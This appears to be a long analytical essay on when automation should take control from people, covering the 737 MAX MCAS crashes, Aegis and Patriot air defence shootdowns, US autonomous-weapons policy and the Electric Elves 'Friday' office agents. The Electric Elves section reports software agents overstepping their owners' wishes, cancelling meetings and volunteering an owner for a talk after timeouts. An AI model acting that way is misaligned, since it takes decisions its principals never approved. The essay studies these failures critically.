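| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims down for 9 seconds, to 2.1 units | The captain pulls with about 90 lb (41 kg), then trims up for 2 seconds |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims down for about 7 seconds | The captain trims up for 9 seconds, to 2.3 units |
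| 05:40:38 | | The crew uses the cutout switches |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more trim, but nothing moves | Both pilots soon pull together |
| 05:41:47 | | The first officer tries the hand wheel and soon reports that it is not working |
| 05:43:11 | | The crew has turned the trim motor back on, tries the autopilot and trims up twice, very briefly |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims down for about 5 seconds, to 1.0 unit | Their pull eases from 100 to 78 lb (45 to 35 kg) |
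| 05:43:44 | The recording ends | |

The cutout switches worked, but the stabiliser was still badly out of position. For about two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull with an average of 94 pounds (43 kg) to stop the nose from dropping. Returning the stabiliser to 4.6 units, its position before the first activation, would have taken about 35 turns of the trim wheel. The aircraft was also above its maximum operating speed, with the engines near takeoff power. The faster it flew, the harder the air pressed on the tail and the stiffer the trim wheel became.

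EAIB does not establish why the crew turned the motor back on. They most likely wanted the electric trim because the trim wheel had not moved. With the power restored, holding the trim switch down would have both moved the stabiliser back and kept MCAS from acting, but the crew made only two short presses, which did neither.

The crew's attempt to engage the autopilot also made sense, because MCAS does not operate while the autopilot is on. But the autopilot engages only if the force on the column is below 5 pounds. The pilots were pulling nearly 20 times as hard and couldn't let go for long enough to engage it.

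Flemisch and his colleagues warned against giving people more authority than they have the ability to use. In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots kept their formal authority, but the automation reduced their ability to use it in flight.

### The assumption about reaction time

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. The NTSB found that Boeing classed this hazard as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the safety requirements for the equipment are. The classification depended on pilots noticing the unwanted trim, correcting it immediately and, if it continued, following the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond this way.

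Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. The crew of flight 610 and the crew who had flown the same aircraft the evening before both took about eight seconds. On flight 302, the captain was already pulling on the column during the first activation, but he didn't use the trim switch until 14 seconds after it began.

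On flight 302, MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.28 units per second. It would move about 0.8 units before a pilot who took three seconds to intervene, and about 2.2 units before one who took eight. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, this difference in response time would hardly have mattered, because the first activation would have ended before either pilot intervened. By raising the limit, Boeing made safety depend much more on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, which it had not tested properly.

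Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning and felt the column get heavier. The stick shaker did not activate, and they received no warnings about speed or altitude. In the real emergencies, the crews had to pick out the trim problem from all the others. The NTSB compares this with the loss of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the cause or the right procedure.

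Rouse argued that overloaded people may not have enough attention to ask a machine for help. Stopping a machine also takes attention, because the crew has to notice what it is doing, distinguish that from other faults, and remember which switch stops it.

Boeing also believed that pilots could counter MCAS by pulling on the column alone. The South China Morning Post reports that in a simulator test after the first crash, investigators and Boeing found that the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. This is consistent with the figures for flight 302, where two full movements of 2.5 units would have taken the stabiliser from 4.6 units to the nose-down end of its range.

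The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to have Boeing redo the MAX assessments that assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, account for every alert they might face, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. The NTSB wanted the same for other airliners certified in the United States, and asked the FAA to alert regulators abroad. It also called for better methods of testing what pilots will do when something fails, and rules requiring manufacturers to use them. KNKT concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with a backup.

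### What the crews and maintenance contributed

There is a serious argument that the crews could have saved these flights. The existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser was to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. The pilots didn't need to know why the stabiliser was moving in order to follow this procedure.

The Lion Air crew that flew the evening before the crash had the same sensor fault and many of the same alerts. They trimmed against MCAS several times, then noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut power to the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta using manual trim and landed safely. They had been correcting the trim before they cut the power, so the stabiliser was probably much closer to the right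 position than on flight 302.

That crew also missed a chance to protect the next one. Its log entry, as KNKT describes it, mentioned the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers flushed an air-data line, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft about four hours before its last flight. In the accident crew's training records, assessors had noted several times that the first officer had trouble with situational awareness and manual flying, and one had written that the captain's teamwork needed to improve.

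On flight 302, the crew let the speed build up and then restored power to the trim motor, contrary to the FAA's instructions. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience, though he was the one who suggested the cutout switches. The US investigators thought the final Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, and they published their comments separately when Ethiopia left them out (NTSB, 2022). The French investigators did the same, according to Flightradar24, which also notes that the Ethiopian report listed only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. The Indonesian investigators had blamed design, training and maintenance together (Euronews, 2019).

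The investigators also disagreed about the left sensor on flight 302. EAIB accepts that a bird may have struck it, but its team found no bird remains or sensor parts beside the runway. EAIB also complains that the sensor's manufacturer did not examine possible electrical faults.

The Indonesian account seems the most convincing. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the first crash, and different actions by either crew might have saved the aircraft. But only one of the three crews that faced this fault landed, although all six pilots were qualified to fly the aircraft. Three flights are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that Boeing couldn't count on crews to respond promptly and correctly. Boeing had also intended the MAX to alert crews when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software mistake meant that the alert worked only if the airline had bought an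 optional display, which neither airline had. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

### Why MCAS was not a rescue system

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) uses the MAX as an example of automation that does not defer to people. It recommends that people have both the ability and the time to monitor the automation and intervene. This fits the crashes better than its recommendation that users always be able to take full control, which addresses part of the problem. The MAX nominally met that requirement already, and one crew did take full control.

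Auto GCAS waits until the pilot has almost no time left to pull up, but MCAS had no comparable test of whether the pilot could cope. It responded to a sensor reading even when the pilots were pulling back on the column. MCAS was meant to change how the controls felt, so Boeing had no reason to make it check whether a pilot was asleep, overloaded or unaware of the danger.

Neither aircraft was at the high angle of attack that MCAS was designed for, but faulty sensors indicated that it was. On flight 302, the false reading had also led the autopilot to lower the nose, so the aircraft was already descending when MCAS first acted and pushed the nose down further. The automation therefore created the sudden event that the pilots were too slow to handle. The usual argument for letting a machine take more control on its own is that it can act faster than a person. In these crashes, that speed worked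 against the pilots, because they had to recognise and reverse each MCAS movement before the next one.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months while Boeing changed it. Boeing describes three changes to MCAS.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | What this does for the pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One sensor could trigger it | Both sensors must agree | One bad sensor no longer gives them an automation fault to diagnose |
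| Number of activations | Could act again five seconds after each correction | Acts only once in response to a false reading | They don't have to keep correcting it |
| Limit on authority | Repeated movements could add up until the column was too heavy | Pilots can always override the total with the column | They can keep the aircraft level while they work out what is wrong |

The sensor comparison alone would probably have prevented both crashes, since the two sensors differed by about 20 degrees on flight 610 and by up to 59 degrees on flight 302. With only two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right, so it has to leave MCAS off. The pilots then lose its help near a stall, but this is a worthwhile tradeoff because airliners rarely get close to a stall and pilots have other warnings if they do.

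The other two changes matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because ice has frozen them at the same angle. If MCAS activates only once, the pilots' correction lasts. On flight 610, the captain had to correct MCAS about every 15 seconds, and the aircraft crashed about a minute after he handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less. With the new design, a pilot could correct the trim once and hand over safely.

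Because the system's authority is now limited, pilots can keep the plane level by pulling on the column, their first instinct, even before they have found the right checklist or switch. They may still have to pull hard for a while, but the force required can't grow with each activation. They can use the cutout switches later, when they have had time to think.

Boeing also rewrote the manuals and training, and promised to make the missing sensor alert available on every MAX. The alert alone would have helped the two crews only modestly, because the accompanying procedure at the time warned that speed and altitude might be wrong but included no steps for pilots to take. The revised procedure directs pilots to the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer of flight 610 was reading while MCAS kept trimming. In its last two recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to set standards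 for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several warnings appear at once, and then to require those systems on airliners.

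## Air defence against attacks too fast for an operator

The 737 MAX crews would have been safer if the automation had not intervened, but a warship under missile attack may sink without automated defences. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a radar-controlled gun, the Phalanx, that could find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby.

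Once a missile is close, a crew may have no time to switch an air-defence weapon to automatic mode. Commanders therefore often decide in advance whether the weapon may fire without an operator's approval.

### From the horizon to the ship

Many anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are fairly close. The distance at which the radar can first detect one is roughly:

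d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers that distance in 30 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all 30 seconds deciding. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, the ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and its interceptor averages 900 metres per second. The interceptor then needs 5.6 seconds to get there, which leaves:

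time to decide = (25.2 − 5) ÷ missile speed in km/s − 5 − 5.6

| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Time to decide | Time to decide if the ship wants a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 84 s | 57 s | 47 s |
| 850 m/s | 30 s | 13 s | None |

The last column includes two seconds for checking whether the first interceptor has hit. To leave time for a second shot at the faster missile, the ship would have to launch its first interceptor before it had begun tracking the missile, so it must either fire two at once or rely on one.

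An officer can easily press a button within thirteen seconds, but must first judge whether the track is really a missile. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has about three seconds for each. Attackers fire many missiles at once for this reason, a tactic called a saturation attack.

Earlier detection would also help. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 380 kilometres away, giving more than seven minutes' warning. A fleet with such an aircraft overhead needs automatic firing less than a ship sailing alone does.

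### How Aegis crews grant authority in advance

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, connects a ship's radar to its computers and missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), in which he describes four modes of the system.

| Mode | What the computer does | What the crew must do before a launch |
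|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks aircraft and missiles | Direct the engagement itself |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to engage the target | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the steps | Decide to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets preset criteria | Nothing, but the crew can stop it |

On the ten-level scale, Auto SM is still at level 5 because a person has to approve the launch. Auto-Special is closest to level 6, but the crew is not guaranteed time to veto.

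The crew writes the criteria in what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which can specify a track's speed, height, direction and distance. The captain decides which statements to activate. A ship near a busy coast in peacetime needs much narrower criteria than one expecting an attack in the open ocean. The crew can also turn a key that physically prevents any launch.

An Aegis ship fires automatically only if its captain has already permitted it, so the system doesn't have to detect whether anyone in the control room is overloaded. In the terms used for HAVEit, the captain holds the control change authority and uses it before the emergency. The HAVEit car, by contrast, could raise the level of automation itself if it assessed the driver as too slow.

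The captain has hours to think about the criteria and can ask others to check them, but must choose them without knowing anything about the particular aircraft or missile that will later meet them. An airliner that strays off course, or a friendly jet with a broken radio, may fit criteria that seemed safe when the captain chose them.

Keeping the decision with the crew doesn't remove this danger. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew decided to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack.

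### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can recommend targets for its crew to approve, or fire automatically unless the crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and displayed it to the battery's crew as one coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

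According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. The board thought it most likely that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed without alerting the aircrew.

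The board also found that the computer's criteria were too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have used. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats, not the threats in Iraq or how to spot a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

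A person approved this launch, so requiring human approval for every launch would not have saved the Tornado. The crew had a full minute, but almost everything they could see came from the computer whose assessment they needed to check.

The next day, a US F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning that a radar was tracking him and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

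On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer who saw the apparent missile ordered the launchers to be made ready. He did not order anyone to fire, but once the launchers were ready, the computer launched two missiles.

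This danger is specific to authority granted in advance. The battery needed two permissions before it could fire by itself, and the crew had already given one. The officer treated the order as a precaution, but it gave the second permission and changed a weapon that could not fire into one that needed no further approval.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. Patriot had successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of the eleven targets it hit were friendly. When attacks are rare and friendly traffic is heavy, even a low error rate can make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets hit. Automatic braking has the same problem because emergencies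 are rare.

The board criticised the poor performance of the electronic identification system and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recognised that a heavy missile attack would require this design, but for the conditions of 2003 it recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

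Giving operators more control would help only if they could use it well. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the system after the war, attributed the accidents partly to people trusting the automation without questioning it. He also criticised training that relied on routine drills. An operator may watch a screen for weeks without a real attack, then have one minute to notice that the computer is wrong.

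### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense adopted its first policy on such weapons in 2012. Its current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, an Aegis ship goes from semi-autonomous to autonomous when its crew activates Auto-Special.

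The directive also has a category for autonomous weapons that an operator supervises. The operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. The definition doesn't set a minimum time that the operator must have to intervene.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The directive exempts a supervised weapon from this review if it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" for a base with people in it, or for a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The weapon must be for use against equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

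The directive does not name Aegis or Patriot, but their automatic modes closely fit the description. The exemption is reasonable because these weapons defend people who could otherwise die within seconds, and militaries have used them for decades. But the exemption depends on the intended target, so a battery meant to shoot down missiles can qualify even though it might misidentify a jet with two people aboard as a missile.

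Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review. Their displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. A display that made this last point clear could have helped the officer who ordered the launchers to be ready near Karbala. The directive also requires the military to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

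The directive may soon change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 instructing the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days, or by early September. In mid-August, *DoW Directives*, the official list of the Department of War (the Defense Department's new secondary name), still had the version of 25 January 2023, with no amendments.

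Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace in a letter to the Pentagon, asking how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an incident by manipulating a system that the military had rushed into use. An automatic air defence is particularly vulnerable to this because it fires at whatever fits its criteria, and an enemy who learned the criteria could try to make a friendly aircraft fit them.

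### Whether a veto lasting seconds is human control

The US government holds that people can exercise enough judgement before the weapon fires. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that US diplomats said in 2016 they had left the phrase vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and where it operates. On this view, an Aegis captain who has chosen narrow criteria for an empty stretch of ocean has already made the important decision, and the veto is an extra safeguard.

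Human Rights Watch took the opposite position in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, arguing that a weapon is in effect fully autonomous if supervision is too limited to matter, even when someone could theoretically stop it. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reached a similar conclusion about air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They found that automation had left operators with a very small but extremely difficult role, because they had to judge the machine's decision quickly without really understanding how it had reached it. Bode and Watts also worried that militaries had gradually come to treat this as normal.

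The 2003 shootdowns support the critics' view of the veto's value. A minute was not enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado, so it is hard to believe that 13 seconds would normally be enough. However, the time available matters less than whether the operator has information the computer lacks. An operator who sees only the computer's symbol could have ten minutes and still accept it. If the Patriot crew had received a message that a Tornado was returning on that route, they might have needed only a few seconds to hold fire.

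The US position is more convincing about when people should make the decision. A person who insists on checking each target may have no time to save the ship from a supersonic missile. But if people make the real decision earlier, that decision needs the stricter rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed such rules in 2021. It wants effective supervision of weapons that select their own targets, and limits on what they may target and on where, in what situations and for how long people may use them. A ship defending itself against missiles for an hour in the open ocean could probably meet these rules, but it would be harder for a battery left in automatic mode under a busy flight path.

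In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to argue that machines cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. Airspace can be less orderly than this suggests, as it was over Iraq in 2003. His own example also complicates the case for human judgement. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and they wounded two fellow Rangers.

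Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security described the talks as unresolved, partly because countries still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of countries and campaign groups want regulation or a ban.

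Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have urged the United States to support a treaty and pass its own law. They also want the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of the waivers that the directive allows for urgent military need. They point out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Automatic missile evasion

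A defender can also try to evade the missile. Automating evasion has one great advantage over automating a launch, because a false alarm doesn't fire a weapon at anyone. In autumn 2025, an AI pilot flew a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA, through evasive manoeuvres against simulated missiles. The project, called Have Remy, became public in February 2026.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) confirms that the AI directly controlled the aircraft and reports more than 100 test points. Two US Air Force participants, Captain Young Wu and First Lieutenant James Wang, described the flights to Aerospace America. Lockheed had developed dozens of AI agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The idea was that an agent able to cope with many slightly wrong versions of an F-16 would probably cope with the real one. The best agents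 moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, about six flights over Edwards Air Force Base.

A two-person crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go" to give the agent control. The agent then flew until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew took over again. A Lockheed executive quoted by Defense One (2026) said that when the missile warning came in, "the pilot didn't have to do anything", which is true of the manoeuvre itself. As with Aegis, people had granted the authority in advance, though here only for a single run.

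The team ran the tests to find out whether skills learned in simulation would transfer to a real aircraft, and the participants agreed that they did. Some missiles were impossible to evade, and the team did not judge the agents by how many they dodged. Most of the flying looked familiar to Wu, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But to go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose over, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Test pilots came to trust automatic ground collision avoidance partly because it flew as they would have flown, so manoeuvres like this may be harder for pilots to accept, even if they work.

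An operational version would also have to determine automatically when to start. In the tests, the crew knew that a simulated missile was coming. On a real mission, a false warning might send the aircraft into a violent turn, perhaps close to the ground or next to another aircraft in formation. Unlike the ground, a missile can come from anywhere, and the best turn depends on its position and motion.

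## Software agents and robots whose user cannot answer in time

A crew under missile attack has seconds to respond. The owner of a software assistant may have minutes or days, but could still be driving, asleep or in a meeting when the software needs a decision. Waiting for the owner may hold up other people, but if the software decides alone, it may do something the owner would never have agreed to.

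Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, a set of office assistants that they built and used themselves (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). Each person had a software agent, a program that acted on their behalf, called Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its owner to give a talk and order lunch. It contacted the owner through a box on the computer screen, a handheld computer or a phone.

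Friday's hardest task was to predict whether its owner would reach a meeting on time. The owner could usually answer this more accurately than Friday, but if the owner didn't reply, colleagues could be left waiting in the meeting room, unsure whether to start.

### Four mistakes that led to a redesign

The first version of Friday learned from its owner's past choices, including which decisions the owner wanted to make personally. For those decisions, Friday asked the owner and waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues turned up to meetings and wasted their time while Friday waited, so the team had it make the decision itself if the owner had not replied after five minutes. This rule is close to level 6 on the ten-level scale.

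The limit helped, but the team saw some dramatic failures once the system was running day and night:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too general a rule from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
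- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, also after the time ran out.

A time limit determines who decides after five minutes, but it doesn't make the software better at deciding. Friday had asked because it was likely to get these decisions wrong, and five minutes without an answer gave it no new information about what the owner wanted. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for how much the delays annoyed everyone else.

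### Asking, waiting and buying time

In the redesigned system, Friday planned a sequence of steps in advance, which Scerri and his colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy. Some steps give the decision to a person or the agent, possibly for a limited time. Others gain time by changing arrangements with other people, such as by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes. Friday might ask the owner, postpone the meeting, keep waiting for a reply and finally decide for itself, which is an upward shift that the machine starts on its own.

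To compare strategies, the team calculated the expected utility of each, meaning its average benefit after subtracting its costs. For a strategy of asking the owner and deciding at time T if there is no reply, the formula is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_owner(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment. Q is the quality of a decision, which depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. W(t) is the harm to other people from waiting until time t for a decision. The first part of the formula covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where none does.

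If Friday postpones the meeting, the harm from waiting drops back to an earlier level and builds up again from there. The postponement itself also does some harm.

Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that people would answer promptly when asked. Under that assumption, the second part of the formula drops out, and the only question is whether interrupting the person is worthwhile.

### When the agent should stop waiting

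If the quality of both parties' decisions stays constant, the best time to stop waiting is when:

chance of a reply in the next moment × (Q_owner − Q_agent) = rise in W over that moment

Before then, a little more waiting is worth its cost on average. Afterwards it is not.

Scerri and colleagues work with a simple version in which the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes and the waiting cost grows exponentially, W(t) = ωe^(ωt). Let ρ be one divided by the average reply time. The stopping time is then:

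T = ln[ρ × (Q_owner − Q_agent) ÷ ω²] ÷ ω

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner's decision is worth 10, Friday's is worth 4, and ω is 0.2 per minute. The team estimated that owners at their desks replied in five minutes on average, so ρ is 0.2 per minute. Friday should then wait ln(0.2 × 6 ÷ 0.04) ÷ 0.2, or about 17 minutes. Owners contacted on a handheld computer took an hour on average, which gives a very different answer.

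| Where the owner is | Friday's decision is worth 4 | Friday's decision is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| At a desk, average reply 5 minutes | Wait 17 minutes | Wait 8 minutes |
| Away, average reply 1 hour | Wait 4.6 minutes | Decide at once |

It makes sense to give less time to the owner who is slower to reply, because each extra minute of waiting is just as bad for colleagues but much less likely to bring an answer from someone who is away.

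The old five-minute limit is about right in only one of the four cases. With the owner at a desk and Friday's decision worth 4, it gives an expected utility of 7.4, compared with 8.9 for waiting 17 minutes. But if Friday waited 17 minutes when the owner was away, the expected utility would be only 0.6, compared with 3.8 for deciding at once.

Friday could also postpone the meeting. Suppose the owner who is away has not replied after 4.6 minutes, and Friday's decision is worth 4. Postponing by 15 minutes gives a 22 per cent chance of a reply in the extra time. The postponement is worthwhile if the harm to colleagues is less than about 0.9. Scerri and colleagues found that extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because it makes little difference if the owner is about to reply anyway or can't be reached.

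The formula's weakest assumption is that the chance of a reply never changes. If someone who usually answers within five minutes has been silent for 15, they have probably left their desk. The formula still treats them as just as likely to answer as before, so an agent that follows it waits too long. Friday's actual software partly corrected for this by tracking where the owner was.

The result also depends on waiting costs growing at an increasing rate. If they grew at a steady rate, neither side of the stopping condition would change over time, so Friday should either decide at once or wait for as long as the costs kept rising.

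### What happened in daily use

The redesigned Friday chose its actions with a Markov decision process, a method that lists the possible situations and works out the best action in each, allowing for what may happen next. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations. The team also set the penalty for a fourth postponement to infinity, so Friday could not postpone a meeting 50 times again.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. None of the four serious mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the owner a few minutes too early.

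This is encouraging, but the users included the researchers who had designed the system, who knew what it could get wrong. Some people also began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later reviewed what had gone wrong and drew lessons about autonomy, privacy and social norms.

The team also varied how much harm came from keeping colleagues waiting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its owner. Friday asked most often when the harm from waiting was moderate. When that harm was low, Friday's mistakes also did little harm, so it had less reason to ask. When it was high, the risk of getting no reply was too great, so Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor. An agent of this kind may therefore take over because delay is harmful, even if it decides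 badly. Inagaki's takeoff computer had a stronger justification, because it took over only when continuing the takeoff was almost always right.

### A rule for switching control between a human and a robot

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, also compare costs to decide who should be in control, but give the human and the machine different rights. At each step, each can do nothing or act to change who has control.

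| Who has control | Only the human acts | Only the machine acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human keeps it | Human keeps it | Machine gets it |
| Machine | Human gets it with probability p | Machine keeps it | Human gets it |

The human can take control alone, but the attempt succeeds only with probability p. The researchers call p the human's "override propensity" and use it to represent how likely the human is to intervene. The machine can neither take control alone nor hand it to a human who does nothing.

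The human and the machine share one aim, to minimise the total cost:

J = final cost + sum over all steps of (g + h if the human acts + a if the machine acts)

Here g is the cost determined by how well the robot is controlled, which depends on who is controlling it. The switching costs h and a include the mental effort of taking over.

The switching rule is easiest to follow with single numbers, although the paper uses matrices. Let D be how much more the rest of the task would cost under the machine than under the human. D is negative if the machine would do better. When the human has control, they should hand it over if the machine would save at least h + a. When the machine has control, there are three options:

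| Option | Expected cost compared with no change |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 |
| The human tries to take over alone | h − p × D |
| Both agree that the human takes over | h + a − D |

The human should try alone, rather than leave the machine in control, if D is greater than h ÷ p, so a human who is less likely to intervene needs a larger D to justify trying. Agreement is better than trying alone if D is greater than a ÷ (1 − p).

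The published rule uses these two comparisons but omits a third, between agreement and no change. With h = 0.3, a = 0.2, p = 0.3 and D = 0.4, it selects an agreed handover with a penalty of 0.5 and a benefit of only 0.4. The mistake matters only when p is low, but that is also when the human is least engaged.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with 1,000 different starting positions and speeds. A second control program stood in for the human, and it corrected errors faster but at a higher cost.

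| Who controls the drone | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always the human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| The human when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| The new rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The new rule's cost was 6 per cent lower than that of leaving the human in control and 11 per cent lower than that of leaving the machine in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which don't match these figures. Banik and Hovakimyan blame the poor result of the error-based rule partly on unnecessary switches, but that rule switched only half as often as theirs and probably did so at the wrong times.

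Each simulated flight lasted three seconds. Drivers in the studies of takeover requests needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over once, so no real person could follow a rule that switches control nearly twice in that time. The test shows that the method can find a better-scoring sequence of switches when the human responds immediately, but it provides no evidence about people who are slow, tired or confused.

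### When the human in control is overwhelmed

When the human has control and can no longer cope, the machine may calculate that it would do far better and ask to take over, but it can't do so unless the human acts too. Rouse described this problem. Under this rule, the automation could not have taken over from the F-16 student who fainted over Arizona until he woke up and agreed.

The model cannot represent this failure. The probability p applies only when the machine has control and the human tries to take it. In the model, a human who has control always carries out their half of a handover when it is worthwhile.

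Treating overload as a higher switching cost, h, would keep an overloaded person in control for longer, because the human hands over only if the machine would save at least h + a. Designers could instead raise g to reflect how badly an overloaded person controls the robot. The rule would then recommend a handover sooner, but the human would still have to agree.

The arrangement works much better if the machine already has control, because the machine then carries on if the human is unconscious or busy. It therefore suits a robot that normally works alone under supervision, which is the use Banik and Hovakimyan have in mind, but is a poor fit for a person steering by hand when the emergency begins.

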